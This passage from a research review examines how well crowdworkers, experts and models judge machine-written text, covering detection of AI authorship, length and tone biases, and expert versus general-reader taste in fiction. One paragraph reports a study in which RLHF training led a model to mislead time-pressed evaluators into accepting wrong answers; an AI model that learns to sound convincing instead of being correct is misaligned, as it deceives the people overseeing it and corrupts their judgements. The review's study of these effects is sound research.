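Most of the readers knew little poetry, and 90.4% read it a few times a year or less. But Porter and Machery found that the more experienced readers did no better. Experience with human writing may not help much if people don't know what machine writing looks like.

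### Readers who use chatbots every day

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested more directly how much familiarity with machine writing matters. They hired freelancers on Upwork to read nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words and decide whether a person or a machine wrote each one. Half came from American publications such as the *New York Times*, and a chatbot wrote the other half, each from the title and subtitle of one of the published articles. The freelancers earned $2 per article, eight times what Clark and colleagues paid per passage, and had to write a paragraph explaining each decision.

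Of the first five freelancers, four rarely or never used chatbots for writing and did about as well as chance. The fifth edited chatbot text every day and judged almost every article correctly. The researchers then recruited four more people with backgrounds like the fifth's, and they did nearly as well on the same 60 articles.

The five frequent users correctly identified 92.7% of the machine-written articles and mislabeled 3.3% of the human ones as machine-written. The other four identified 56.7% and mislabeled about 52%. Both groups were confident, with average ratings of 4.39 and 4.03 out of 5. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), a study of fake product reviews, found no significant correlation between confidence and accuracy.

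The five frequent users then judged 240 more articles, some of which the researchers had tried to disguise. For the hardest set, the researchers paid the five for lists of the clues they used, turned the lists into a guide and told OpenAI's o1-pro to write articles that avoided those clues. The five's majority vote was still right on all 60 articles in that set, and on 299 of the 300 articles overall.

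Individually, the five were less reliable than their vote. Over the whole study, four of them were right between 88% and 96% of the time, and the fifth about 79%. The fifth did well until the study introduced o1-pro, then caught only 16.7% of its ordinary articles and none of the disguised ones, because their contractions and slang seemed human. The vote stayed accurate because the five relied on different clues, whereas voting would not help a crowd whose members are each guessing. One of the five noticed that most of the GPT-4o articles mentioned someone called Emily or Sarah, and another judged whether the quotations sounded natural.

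The two groups interpreted the same features differently:

| Feature | Readers who rarely used chatbots for writing | Frequent users |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Any unusual or "fancy" word suggested a machine | Particular words that chatbots overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", suggested a machine |
| Grammar | Correct grammar suggested a person | Small errors suggested a person |
| Tone | A neutral tone suggested a machine | A neutral tone was not enough |

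Many of Clark's workers had made the same mistake about grammar four years earlier. It is hard to correct without reading a lot of text that you know a machine wrote, as people who edit such text for a living do.

Nine people is a small sample. The frequent users also did a lot of editing, copywriting or creative writing, so their skill may come partly from that work. But professional knowledge alone does not seem to be enough. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a survey in which academic peer reviewers could not distinguish human-written from machine-written abstracts significantly better than chance.

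### Newer tests

General readers still do badly in more recent studies. In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, participants recognised therapists' replies 56.1% of the time and ChatGPT's 51.2%. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) report that 1,054 people could not distinguish news written by people from news written by six models, the newest of which was GPT-4o.

That last result is weak evidence because about 98% of the items came from machines, leaving very few human ones for comparison. The counts are also inconsistent, since Loth and colleagues state that every participant judged at least five items, which would make at least 5,270 judgements, but report only 2,318.

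Machines have become much better than most people at recognizing machine-written text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked chatbots who wrote each of about 36,000 documents, including fiction, student essays and news. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the fully machine-written texts and wrongly identified one of 9,687 human authors as a machine. Claude Opus 5.5 also named the company behind 98% of the stories and articles generated by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Text from current models therefore still contains plenty of evidence of its origin, although some of it may be too subtle for a person to see.

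A story's plot and the way it is told give some evidence of whether a person or a machine wrote it. *StoryScope* (2026) compared human stories with those of five models and could still tell them apart by narrative choices after the researchers had edited the style, scoring 93.9% on a measure that counts both classes equally. Those stories averaged about 5,000 words, and crowdworkers who see only the first 100 or 150 have much less of this evidence.

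### What a failed guess shows about a rater

A worker may score 50% because they aren't reading, because the text contains no usable clue, or because they don't know the clue that is there. Russell's four less experienced readers earned good money and wrote a paragraph about every article, so carelessness is unlikely to explain their score of about 52%. A score near chance therefore doesn't prove that a crowdworker was careless.

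A better way to check whether workers are reading is to include some texts that a careful person would certainly get right. GPT-2's stories came closest to this in Clark's study. Workers were right 62% of the time, so at least some were paying attention, but this is unimpressive given that GPT-2's stories often became incoherent.

Guessing who wrote a text is also a different skill from judging its quality. In *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, people identified the author correctly 76% of the time. But when they judged the quality of ten pairs of texts, they rated the human's and the machine's equally in six pairs, preferred the machine's in three and preferred the human's in one. Noticing that the name Emily appears in every article helps a rater identify a chatbot's writing, but it is little help in judging whether an article is good.

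A rater may be unable to tell whether a person or a machine wrote two stories and still notice that one contradicts itself halfway through. When a researcher is comparing two programs, every story comes from a machine, so it only matters whether raters notice problems like that contradiction. A test of authorship doesn't measure this.

Authorship matters when researchers use the ratings to claim that a program writes as well as people. Equal scores could mean that the writing is equally good, or that the raters missed differences a more attentive or experienced reader would have seen. In either case, workers would fail to tell whether a person or a machine wrote the text, so their failure doesn't show which explanation is right.

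## What do crowdworkers respond to when they rate a long text?

Crowdworkers who rate quickly seem to respond mostly to what they can notice without close reading, such as a text's length, its grammar and how confident it sounds. Their pay rarely covers the time that close reading takes, and the gap grows with the length of the text. Most of the direct evidence comes from ratings of answers to questions, because researchers can plant a false statement in an answer and see whether raters catch it. Planting a flaw in a plot is harder, so the conclusion about stories is partly an inference.

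### What careful reading costs a worker

Karpinska and colleagues paid workers 20 cents a story, so the worker who averaged 22 seconds per story earned about $33 an hour. At the teachers' pace of 70 seconds, the same worker would have earned about $10 an hour. Workers risked little by working fast, because a story rating has no correct answer to check it against.

A worker who skims a story for a few seconds can see whether the sentences are grammatical, what the tone is and roughly what the story is about. It takes longer to see whether the ending follows from the beginning, whether a dead character reappears or whether the plot is a familiar one. A worker who has only skimmed the story still has to rate its coherence, and the easiest thing to base that rating on is the general impression the sentences made.

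The limited evidence on which qualities crowdworkers judge well fits this account. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a study that found usefulness and repetition very hard for crowdworkers to assess, but found crowdworkers suitable for rating other qualities if researchers interpret the results carefully. Readers have to remember what came earlier in a text to notice repetition.

Working times also support this. The teachers spent longer on GPT-2's stories than on the human ones, but the workers' average fell from 135 seconds on the human stories to 92 on GPT-2's. Different workers rated each set, so the comparison is only suggestive.

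### How much of a story fits into 40 seconds

We assume people read 250 words a minute. The teachers' times are consistent with this, since they would read a 135-word story in 32 seconds and have 38 seconds left for the four questions. The table compares reading times for longer stories with the 40-second cut-off below which Karpinska and colleagues discarded a worker's ratings.

| Length of story | Time to read it once | Share read in 40 seconds | Chance of reading both halves of a contradiction |
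|---|---|---|---|
| 135 words | 32 seconds | All | 100% |
| 500 words | 2 minutes | 33% | 11% |
| 1,500 words | 6 minutes | 11% | 1% |
| 5,000 words | 20 minutes | 3% | 0.1% |

The last column is a simple illustration in which a character is an only child in one sentence and has a sister in another, and each sentence could be anywhere in the story. A rater who reads a third of the story has a one-in-three chance of reading each sentence and a one-in-nine chance of reading both. If the story also has one grammatical mistake per 100 words, the rater will find one or two in 40 seconds of reading, whatever the story's length. As stories get longer, a skimmer therefore still gets about the same evidence about grammar but almost none about consistency.

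Many skimmers read the opening and glance at the end rather than reading at random, so they might catch some contradictions. The exact reading speed doesn't matter much, since a 1,500-word story takes five minutes at 300 words a minute and seven and a half at 200.

Full reading is expensive. If the four questions still take 38 seconds, a 1,500-word story takes over six and a half minutes to read and rate, which costs about $1.55 at $14 an hour. Three ratings each for 200 stories would cost about $930 before fees, compared with the $120 that Karpinska and colleagues paid for their short openings. Researchers have mostly avoided the expense by keeping texts short. In the survey of 45 papers, 28 had workers rate single sentences and 14 had them rate paragraphs, the usual length for stories.

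### What skimmers miss in long fiction

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) measured how much people miss when they skim. The paper presents a reading test for language models, built from texts that averaged about 5,000 tokens (words and punctuation marks). Three quarters of the texts were fiction, mostly science fiction. Freelance writers read each text in full and wrote four-option multiple-choice questions.

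Mechanical Turk workers then answered the questions under two conditions. In the speed test, a worker read the question, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more to answer. In the untimed test, a worker read the whole text and answered 20 questions, which took 50 to 60 minutes.

Five workers attempted each question in the speed test. Most of them were wrong on half of the questions overall and on 55% of the questions about fiction. When untimed readers answered a sample of 367 questions, their majority vote was right 93.5% of the time.

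The workers who skimmed were probably trying to answer correctly. They earned 20 cents for each right answer, and the researchers included an easy question in each batch to check that workers were doing far better than chance. The average bonus of $1.03 implies that a typical worker got about five out of ten questions right, compared with two or three from guessing.

The test exaggerates the problem in one way, because the question writers earned bonuses for questions that skimmers got wrong. It also understates the problem, because the skimmers knew what they were looking for and could search for a keyword, while someone rating a story doesn't know in advance which details to look for. The test also measured comprehension, and nobody rated how good the stories were. A direct test would time people as they rate whole stories and check whether the quicker ones miss flaws that the slower ones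 catch.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used the same reading test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* to study how people judge a model's answers under time pressure. Evaluators had about three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. After the researchers trained the model on human preferences, it did no better on the test, but the evaluators' false positive rate (how often they accepted a wrong answer) rose by 24.1%. Evaluators who lacked the time to check an answer apparently judged it by how convincing it sounded.

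### Answers with planted errors

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested which faults raters notice. They chose 40 everyday questions, such as how to deal with stress, and excluded creative writing because it depends too much on taste. GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of each answer, some correct and others with factual, spelling or grammatical errors, with each kind at about 100 words and at about 50. Wu and Aji checked the answers by hand and edited those where GPT-4 had not followed instructions.

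Wu and Aji recruited 377 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, each with more than 5,000 completed tasks and a success rate of at least 99%. The workers saw two answers side by side and chose the better one or called it a tie, and they had to wait 20 seconds before submitting. Twenty people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country judged a sample of 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. Wu and Aji call this group experts, but "graduates" is a better name because they qualified by degree, not by training in judging writing. GPT-4 and Claude-1, an early Anthropic model, also judged the answers.

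The researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, and started every version at 1,000. If one version leads another by d points, its expected share of wins, counting a tie as half a win, is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). A lead of 100 points means an expected share of 64%.

| Answer | Crowdworkers | Graduates | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
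| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| One minor factual error, 100 words | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Spelling errors, 100 words | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Grammatical errors, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

Based on the crowdworkers' ratings, a correct answer would be expected to take only 59% of the points against an equally long answer with several major errors, compared with 83% based on the graduates' ratings. The errors were obvious. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and an invented combination of yoga and flute-playing.

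Length mattered more to the workers than accuracy did. Halving a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points, while filling it with major errors lowered it by 66 and bad grammar by 76. Based on these ratings, a long answer with major errors would have an expected score of 58% against a short correct one, compared with 31% based on the graduates' ratings.

The paper's title therefore only partly describes the crowdworkers. They did not penalize bad grammar much more than false claims, and reacted weakly to both. Only the two models clearly put language above truth, ranking the ungrammatical answers below the ones with major factual errors. The graduates ranked the ungrammatical answers higher, by a wide margin.

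The 20-second delay was too short to ensure that anyone read the answers. At 250 words a minute, two 50-word answers take 24 seconds to read and two 100-word answers take 48. The delay would stop a worker from clicking at once, but not from skimming.

Wu and Aji then asked for separate judgements of accuracy, helpfulness and language. This made GPT-4 better at ranking answers by their factual errors, but it did not help the crowdworkers. For accuracy, the crowdworkers gave short correct answers 963 points, short answers with major errors 955, and long correct answers 1056. They rated short correct answers 93 points lower than long correct ones, although neither contained errors.

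Agreement between the groups was poor. Cohen's kappa was 0.08 between crowdworkers and graduates, but only 0.09 between graduates and GPT-4. The graduates' ratings are also less certain than the workers' because they come from so few comparisons.

### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether tone affects what raters notice. They had several language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to be authoritative or cautious, or to use simple or complex language. One group of workers from Prolific rated the overall quality of each text from 1 to 5. A second group marked which kinds of error it contained, and a third rated how assertive and complex it was.

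The instructions might have changed how many errors the texts contained, so the researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. The workers missed many of the factual errors the researchers found, and missed more of them in assertive texts than in cautious ones. They also reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in the ordinary ones. The researchers had found fewer in the cautious texts, apparently because those texts were shorter and made fewer claims. Complex language had no such effect on how many factual errors the workers reported.

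The researchers admit that their checks are not strictly unbiased. They also left out texts in which the model refused the request, which made up 24% of the cautious texts and 3.5% of the ordinary ones, but report that including them does not change the conclusions much.

Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with the overall quality score, but this is weak evidence that tone misled the workers, because better answers may simply sound more assured. The gap between the workers' error counts and the researchers' is stronger evidence.

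In an earlier experiment in the same paper, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers a text that the model had written for a different request. The workers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as containing more factual errors and contradicting itself more often, though neither depends on the request. The researchers suspect that people form an early opinion of a text and that this affects their other answers. If raters do the same with stories, smooth opening sentences could raise a story's score for coherence.

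### Longer texts win, even among lawyers

Length may influence expert raters as well as crowdworkers. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers compared drafts of legal work that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers chose the draft of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, but that draft was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so they might have been responding to its quality or its length.

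To separate the two, the researchers kept each top-level draft and had the model rewrite the weaker one to exceed it by as many words as it had fallen short. For example, a 600-word draft paired with a 1,000-word one would grow to about 1,400 words. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of these pairs. They preferred the top-level draft 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before the change.

Yang and colleagues estimate the two effects by assuming that the change reversed the effect of length and left the effect of quality alone:

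- preference before = 50% + quality + length = 70.3%
- preference after = 50% + quality − length = 43.7%

Length then accounts for 13.3 percentage points and quality for 7.0, so about two thirds of the original advantage came with length. This estimate is rough, and quality's share could be anywhere from 6% to 57%. Longer drafts may also have contained more useful analysis, in which case the lawyers were right to prefer them.

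The size of the length difference hardly mattered. In the original comparisons, the lawyers chose the better draft 64.0% of the time when the two were closest in length and 65.7% of the time when they were furthest apart. They may have been responding to which draft was longer, regardless of how much longer.

These findings also weaken one argument for pairwise comparison. In the same study, comparisons recovered the intended order more often than scoring against a list of criteria did (66.9% versus 54.2%), but some of that advantage may have come from text length.

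A smaller experiment suggests that people rate longer texts higher partly because they can see the length. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), 106 people from Prolific rated responses that they either read or heard. Both groups rated longer responses higher, but the effect was about 40% stronger for readers, who can see how long a text is before they start it. This difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

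There is less evidence about formatting. The *compar:IA* paper (2026), about a French government website where the public compares chatbots, warns that some users may not read both answers and may judge by length, tone, formatting or even emojis, but it did not measure these effects. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), in a review of earlier work, reports that people prefer responses that agree with them, which matters more for advice than for fiction.

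Researchers who don't limit how much each program writes risk favoring the one that writes the most. In fiction, though, a preference for length is harder to treat as an error, since a longer story may have room for better characters.

### Low effort, low skill, poor calibration or taste?

Crowdworkers may give high scores to fluent but flawed stories because they don't read the text, lack the skill to see the flaws, see the flaws but have no settled scale for scoring them, or like plain, fluent prose. The remedy depends on the cause, because paying more won't help if workers read a story carefully and enjoyed it.

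Pang and colleagues provide the best test of whether crowdworkers are limited by time and effort or by skill. They recruited 45 Mechanical Turk workers for a speed test and an untimed test. The untimed workers earned about $16 an hour, more than half of it in bonuses for accuracy, and they agreed closely on the reading questions, with a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71. So at least some crowdworkers can follow 5,000 words of fiction when the pay is high enough. These workers were better than average, though, because they had passed a qualification process and the researchers dropped anyone whose accuracy fell below 75%.

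Even those careful readers agreed little on matters of opinion. Alpha was 0.12 when they judged how much of the text a question required and 0.21 when they chose the most tempting wrong answer. More effort would probably not make raters agree closely on how enjoyable a story is.

In Hosking's study, workers correctly scored the text written for a different request below its partner over 97% of the time. This doesn't rule out low effort, because a quick skim is enough to see that a recipe doesn't answer a question about shoes. The check shows that the workers looked at the texts, but it gives much less evidence about whether they tried to verify any facts.

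Researchers can separate the effects of effort and calibration by changing what workers see without paying them for more time. When Karpinska and colleagues paid workers 35 cents to rate two stories side by side, less per story than for one alone, the gap between ratings of human and GPT-2 stories widened. Better calibration is a likelier reason than more effort. But calibration can't fully explain crowd ratings, because Wu and Aji's workers only had to choose between two answers, with no scale to calibrate, and still hardly penalised major errors.

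The same comparison helps to separate calibration from skill. The graduates also chose between pairs, so a better sense of the scale can't explain their sharper judgements. The cause could be skill or time, since the graduates spent about two minutes on each comparison and the workers had to spend only 20 seconds. Giving both groups two minutes and a bonus for catching planted errors would show how much of the gap is due to skill.

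Taste is the hardest of the four explanations to test. Showing workers both human and GPT-2 stories helps separate it from calibration. Workers who really like GPT-2's prose should still like it after seeing human stories, but workers who saw both gave the human stories clearly higher marks for likability. To separate taste from low effort, researchers could ask questions about the ending and compare ratings from people who answer correctly with ratings from those who don't. To separate taste from low skill, they could have each rater mark a story's flaws before scoring it. If a rater marks a contradiction and still prefers the story, the preference is a matter of taste. Hosking and colleagues came close to this test and found that factual errors lowered overall scores much less than refusals did, but different people marked the errors and gave the scores.

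Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, make the strongest case that ratings depend on the reader's taste. They collected the ratings of 101 people across five sets of stories and measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes in emotion. They trained a separate model to predict each reader's preferences, then grouped readers by the features that mattered most. One group, mostly non-experts, gave most weight to readability and richness of language, while the other, mostly experts, gave more weight to how themes develop and how the emotional tone changes.

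That pattern could reflect a real difference in what people enjoy. But ratings from someone who reads only the first few lines would also depend on readability, so the models can't separate a preference for plain prose from a habit of skimming. The non-experts and experts also mostly rated different stories, so some of the difference between the groups may come from the stories.

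## When general readers and trained writers disagree, is it error or taste?

Trained writers and general readers can lean toward different passages when comparing the same pair. Random clicking can't explain this, because it would split the general readers' choices evenly. General readers may like different things, or they may share a habit, such as skimming for smooth sentences, that makes them miss what trained writers notice. There is evidence for both explanations, and one cheap experiment would help to tell them apart.

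### Imitating fifty authors

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had people and language models write short passages in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood, Han Kang and Ernest Hemingway.

The human passages came from 28 writers, mostly from leading American creative-writing programmes. All but one had finished or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the highest degree in creative writing. For each passage, the writers received 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style and a summary of the scene to write. They had no time limit and earned $75 for up to 450 words.

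GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. All three came out in 2024 and are several generations old, so the percentages below may not hold for current models.

The researchers paired each of the 150 human passages with a machine-generated version of the same scene. Readers chose the better-written passage without knowing who wrote either one, and could not choose a tie. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to its style.

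The judges were the 28 writers and 516 general readers from Prolific. The writers never judged their own work and earned $7.50 for each comparison of quality. The general readers had college degrees, were born in the United States or Britain, and earned about $15 an hour. Three trained writers and 19 general readers judged each pair, and everyone had to explain each choice in two or three sentences.

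Both groups judged the same pairs, so differences between the texts can't explain why the groups disagreed.

### Opposite preferences

In a second round, Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the books of each of 30 living authors and had each copy write the scene for its author. Three trained writers and 21 general readers judged each of the 90 new pairs, bringing the total for both rounds to 10,920 judgements. The table shows how often readers chose the machine's passage.

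| Model | Quality, trained writers | Quality, general readers | Style, trained writers | Style, general readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 62% | 32% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43% | 60% | 38% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19% | 50% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4o trained on the author's books | 58% | 70% | 74% | 80% |

Trained writers thought Claude wrote much better than GPT-4o and Gemini, while general readers rated GPT-4o and Claude about equally and Gemini lower. A company choosing among these three models would get different advice from each group.

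Chakrabarty and colleagues report their main results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than the percentages. For quality, the ratio across the first three models was 0.13 among trained writers and 1.82 among general readers. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and higher numbers favour the machine. The ratio divides the odds that a reader picks the machine's passage by the odds that they pick the human one. Since a reader must pick exactly one, the second odds are the first turned upside down, so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds:

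odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²,

where p is the share of choices that went to the machine. The 0.13 therefore means that trained writers chose the machine about 27% of the time, and the 1.82 means that general readers chose it about 57% of the time. The researchers describe the trained writers' preference for human text as "six- to eight-fold", but the writers actually picked the human passage 2.7 times as often as the machine's.

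After the model's extra training, both groups favoured its text. The odds ratios for quality rose to 1.87 among trained writers (58% of choices) and 5.42 among general readers (70%). For style, they were 8.16 among trained writers and 16.65 among general readers.

The two groups therefore agreed that the extra training helped, but not on how much. On quality, GPT-4o's share rose by 39 points among trained writers and by 8 among general readers. The comparison is rough because the first round covered 50 authors and the second only 30. Still, a researcher who relied on general readers would have seen only a modest gain.

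The machine's text also had a small advantage in the second round. The researchers had GPT-4o correct the grammar and spelling of the specially trained models' passages before anyone judged them, so that minor slips wouldn't affect the result, but at least one human passage still contained the misspelling "fanatasizing". If general readers pay particular attention to surface fluency, this would have raised the machine's share more among them than among trained writers.

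### A second paper about the same writers

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports results from 28 expert judges and 131 general readers. It is a further analysis of the same project, not an independent replication. Both papers have the same 28 experts, design, ethics approval and expert agreement coefficients. The 131 general readers may be an early part of the 516, because the latest version of the first paper refers to an earlier analysis with fewer general readers.

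This time the researchers counted majority votes, with three trained writers and five general readers for each pair. With the ordinary prompted models, a majority of the trained writers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs, and a majority of the general readers did in 44.0%. The 82.7% comes from the same judgements as the 73% in the first paper, which was the share of trained writers' individual choices that went to human passages. The majority figure is higher because it leaves out the dissenter when two writers choose the human passage and one chooses the machine's.

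With the specially trained models, a majority of trained writers preferred the machine's passage in 62.2% of pairs, and a majority of general readers did in 68.9%. The difference was not statistically significant, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon conclude that the extra training makes AI writing indistinguishable even to trained writers. The larger sample, with 516 general readers, weakens the idea that the two groups converged. In that sample, the share preferring the machine's passage for quality was 58% among trained writers and 70% among general readers, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller analysis probably had too few votes to detect it.

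### Low agreement with a real preference

The general readers hardly agreed with one another. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters. On quality, kappa was 0.08 among general readers in the first round and 0.12 in the second, compared with 0.41 and 0.67 among trained writers.

It is tempting to read 0.08 as proof that general readers were choosing at random. A simple example shows why that is wrong. In the first round, GPT-4o won 62% of general readers' choices on quality. Suppose every reader picks the machine's passage with a probability of 62%, independently of the other readers and whichever pair they are looking at. Two readers will both pick the machine's passage 0.62 × 0.62 = 38.44% of the time and both pick the human one 0.38 × 0.38 = 14.44% of the time, so they agree on about 52.9% of pairs. Kappa calculates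 chance agreement from the same overall shares, so chance agreement is also 52.9%:

kappa = (0.529 − 0.529) / (1 − 0.529) = 0.

Yet the group's preference is real. In 950 choices about quality, general readers picked GPT-4o's passages 62% of the time. If they had no preference, that share would fall between 47% and 53% about 95 times in 100.

Kappa is high when readers agree about which pairs have the better machine passage. A preference for one source that applies equally to every pair doesn't raise kappa, because it raises observed agreement and chance agreement together. The trained writers showed the opposite pattern in the second round. They chose the machine's passage only 58% of the time, but they largely agreed about which of its passages were better than the human ones.

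The table compares these figures for quality. The last column shows how often two readers from the same group would choose the same passage, calculated from the kappas and the overall shares.

| Readers and machine text | Odds ratio | Share choosing the machine | Kappa | Two readers agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, prompted models | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 | 77% |
| General readers, prompted models | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 | 55% |
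| Trained writers, model trained on the author's books | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 | 84% |
| General readers, model trained on the author's books | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 | 63% |

The increase in the trained writers' kappa from 0.41 to 0.67 overstates how much their agreement improved. In the first round they mostly chose the human passage, so they would often have agreed by chance, which lowers kappa. Their raw agreement rose only from 77% to 84%.

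Random clicking pulls a result toward an even split, so it can hide a preference but cannot create one. If 40% of the general readers had clicked at random, the other 60% would have needed to choose GPT-4o's passage 70% of the time for the total to reach 62%. So if some of the 516 were careless in this way, the careful readers chose GPT-4o's passage more than 62% of the time.

But careless readers can all err in the same direction, for example if they skim both passages and pick the one that sounds smoother. So the general readers' preference could be bias, even though it can't be noise.

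### What trained writers notice

One argument for treating trained writers as the better measure is that they give reasons anyone can understand by looking at the text. One scene, in the style of Tony Tulathimutte, is about a man who comes out to his family and coworkers by email and is disappointed when nobody makes a fuss. All three trained writers preferred the human version to GPT-4o's. Two of them objected to GPT-4o's comparison of the following weeks to an overcooked spaghetti noodle, and two objected to its email subject lines that were like tarot cards.

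Chakrabarty and Dhillon found this pattern across the written explanations. Trained writers gave longer explanations (126 words on average, against 79), quoted particular lines more often and discussed how a passage got its effect. General readers more often said that a passage flowed well, was better organised or was easier to follow. One general reader complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for them.

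Longer explanations don't prove that trained writers judge better, since they have practice in explaining what they think of a text. The results for style are stronger evidence that general readers missed something. There is no correct answer to check quality ratings against, but in the style task readers could compare both passages with the author's original. In comparisons with prompted models, trained writers chose the human imitation about 71% of the time, with a kappa of 0.58. General readers were almost evenly split, with an odds ratio of 1.06 and a kappa of 0.10. A liking for plain prose doesn't explain this, because the task was to judge which passage was more like the original.

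General readers could judge style when the difference was large. The specially trained model was bad at imitating Tulathimutte, and readers chose its passage as the closer match in only 13 of 72 judgements. Trained writers made nine of those 72 judgements, so general readers must have chosen the human passage in at least 50 of the other 63. So they were paying some attention to the original, but probably missed subtler differences.

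Literary scholars have made a broader argument for trained judges. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025), Aleman Manzanarez, de la Cruz Arana and colleagues criticise Porter and Machery's study, in which readers tended to prefer ChatGPT's poems to those of famous poets. Two thirds of those readers did not know the poet whose work they were judging. Aleman Manzanarez and colleagues draw on reception theory, which holds that readers use their own knowledge and experience to help create a text's meaning. They argue that readers who know little poetry will rate a poem that is easy to read above one that becomes richer with interpretation.

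Their alternative is a 15-item questionnaire for very short stories, modelled on how publishers evaluate submissions. Scholars with doctorates who used it to rate human-written stories tended to give higher scores to those by more experienced authors. That is encouraging, although the sample was small and the stories were all in Spanish.

Reception theory doesn't clearly favour experts. If meaning depends partly on the reader, a casual reader's response to a poem is also genuine. The theory explains why the two groups differ, but giving more weight to experts' judgement requires a further claim, that what they see in a text is worth more.

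### Reasons to doubt the trained writers

High agreement among the trained writers may partly reflect their shared education. They were aged 25 to 35, came from a small number of programmes and had all taught undergraduate writing. They also wrote the human passages, so although nobody judged their own work, they all judged work by people with very similar training. If those programmes teach a particular kind of restraint, their graduates will recognise and reward it in one another's writing. General readers who don't share that taste would then look like poor judges.

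The trained writers may also have marked some passages down because they sounded like a chatbot. The AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted models' passages as machine-written. In that round, trained writers tended to reject passages with high detection scores, and general readers did not. Clichés, which the researchers counted separately, accounted for only 16% of the link between a passage's detection score and the trained writers' choices. The rest could come from other faults in the writing or from dislike of a familiar chatbot style.

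The second round is some evidence against this explanation. Pangram flagged only 3% of the specially trained models' passages as AI-written. If the trained writers had agreed mainly because they could spot machine text, they should have agreed less about quality once its usual signs disappeared. Instead they agreed more, and they mostly chose the machine's passages. This suggests that they were judging the writing, and that the prompted models really had written worse.

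A few weeks after the judging, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the 28 writers and showed them pairs in which they had preferred a machine's passage to another writer's. One writer admitted to having been "looking primarily for just readability" and worried about choosing the easier passage over the more unusual one. Critics find the same fault in general readers. The writer said this only after learning that a machine wrote the passage, so the writer may have recognized a real mistake or may have been explaining away an embarrassing choice. Either way, trained writers don't always apply the standards they say they hold.

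### General readers as the audience

The argument for relying on general readers is that most books are written for them. Chakrabarty and colleagues were interested in copyright law, where one question is whether AI writing can take sales from human authors. For that question, buyers' preferences matter more than critics'. If buyers choose the AI writing 57% of the time, human authors can lose sales even when trained writers prefer their work.

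Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their college-educated readers as generally representative of people who buy books, which is plausible but weakly supported. They screened readers on education, birthplace and approval rate, but not on whether they read fiction. Choosing between two short passages for pay is also different from choosing a novel. They cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages without knowing who wrote them, and 54% preferred the AI's. That group was much larger and leaned similarly, but its members had chosen to take a quiz about AI writing.

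The same research group has interpreted general readers' low agreement both as taste and as error. In the first paper, Chakrabarty and colleagues say they expected it because tastes in literature vary. In the second, Chakrabarty and Dhillon call the general readers inconsistent and conclude that researchers should recruit experts for tasks like this. A low kappa fits either interpretation because it doesn't show why people disagreed.

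Marco and colleagues, whose reader profiles came up in the last section, give the fullest argument that disagreement reflects taste. They start from a simple formula in which each reader gives a weight to each feature of a text, and the reader's overall liking is the weighted sum:

liking = weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + …

Suppose story A scores 0.9 for readability and 0.3 for variety of style, while story B scores 0.4 and 0.8. A reader who gives readability a weight of 0.7 and variety 0.3 will score A at 0.72 and B at 0.52. A reader with the opposite weights will score A at 0.48 and B at 0.68. They disagree completely, and neither has made a mistake. (To estimate real readers' weights, Marco and colleagues used a more flexible model, because it predicted their choices better than a simple sum.)

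Marco and colleagues found that the human stories experts favoured scored lower for local coherence, a measure of how closely each sentence's meaning follows from the one before. They suggest that experts may enjoy less predictable transitions. A crowdworker asked to rate "how well the sentences fit together" would probably mark a story down for those same transitions.

Their figures on how often readers scored a machine's story above a human's are less convincing as evidence about taste:

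| Readers | Human writers | Machine | Machine preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Average writers | A version of BART trained on the task | 58% |
| 10 literature students | Five authors answering one prompt | 12 language models | 23% |
| 6 critics | Patricio Pron, an established novelist | GPT-4 | 13% |
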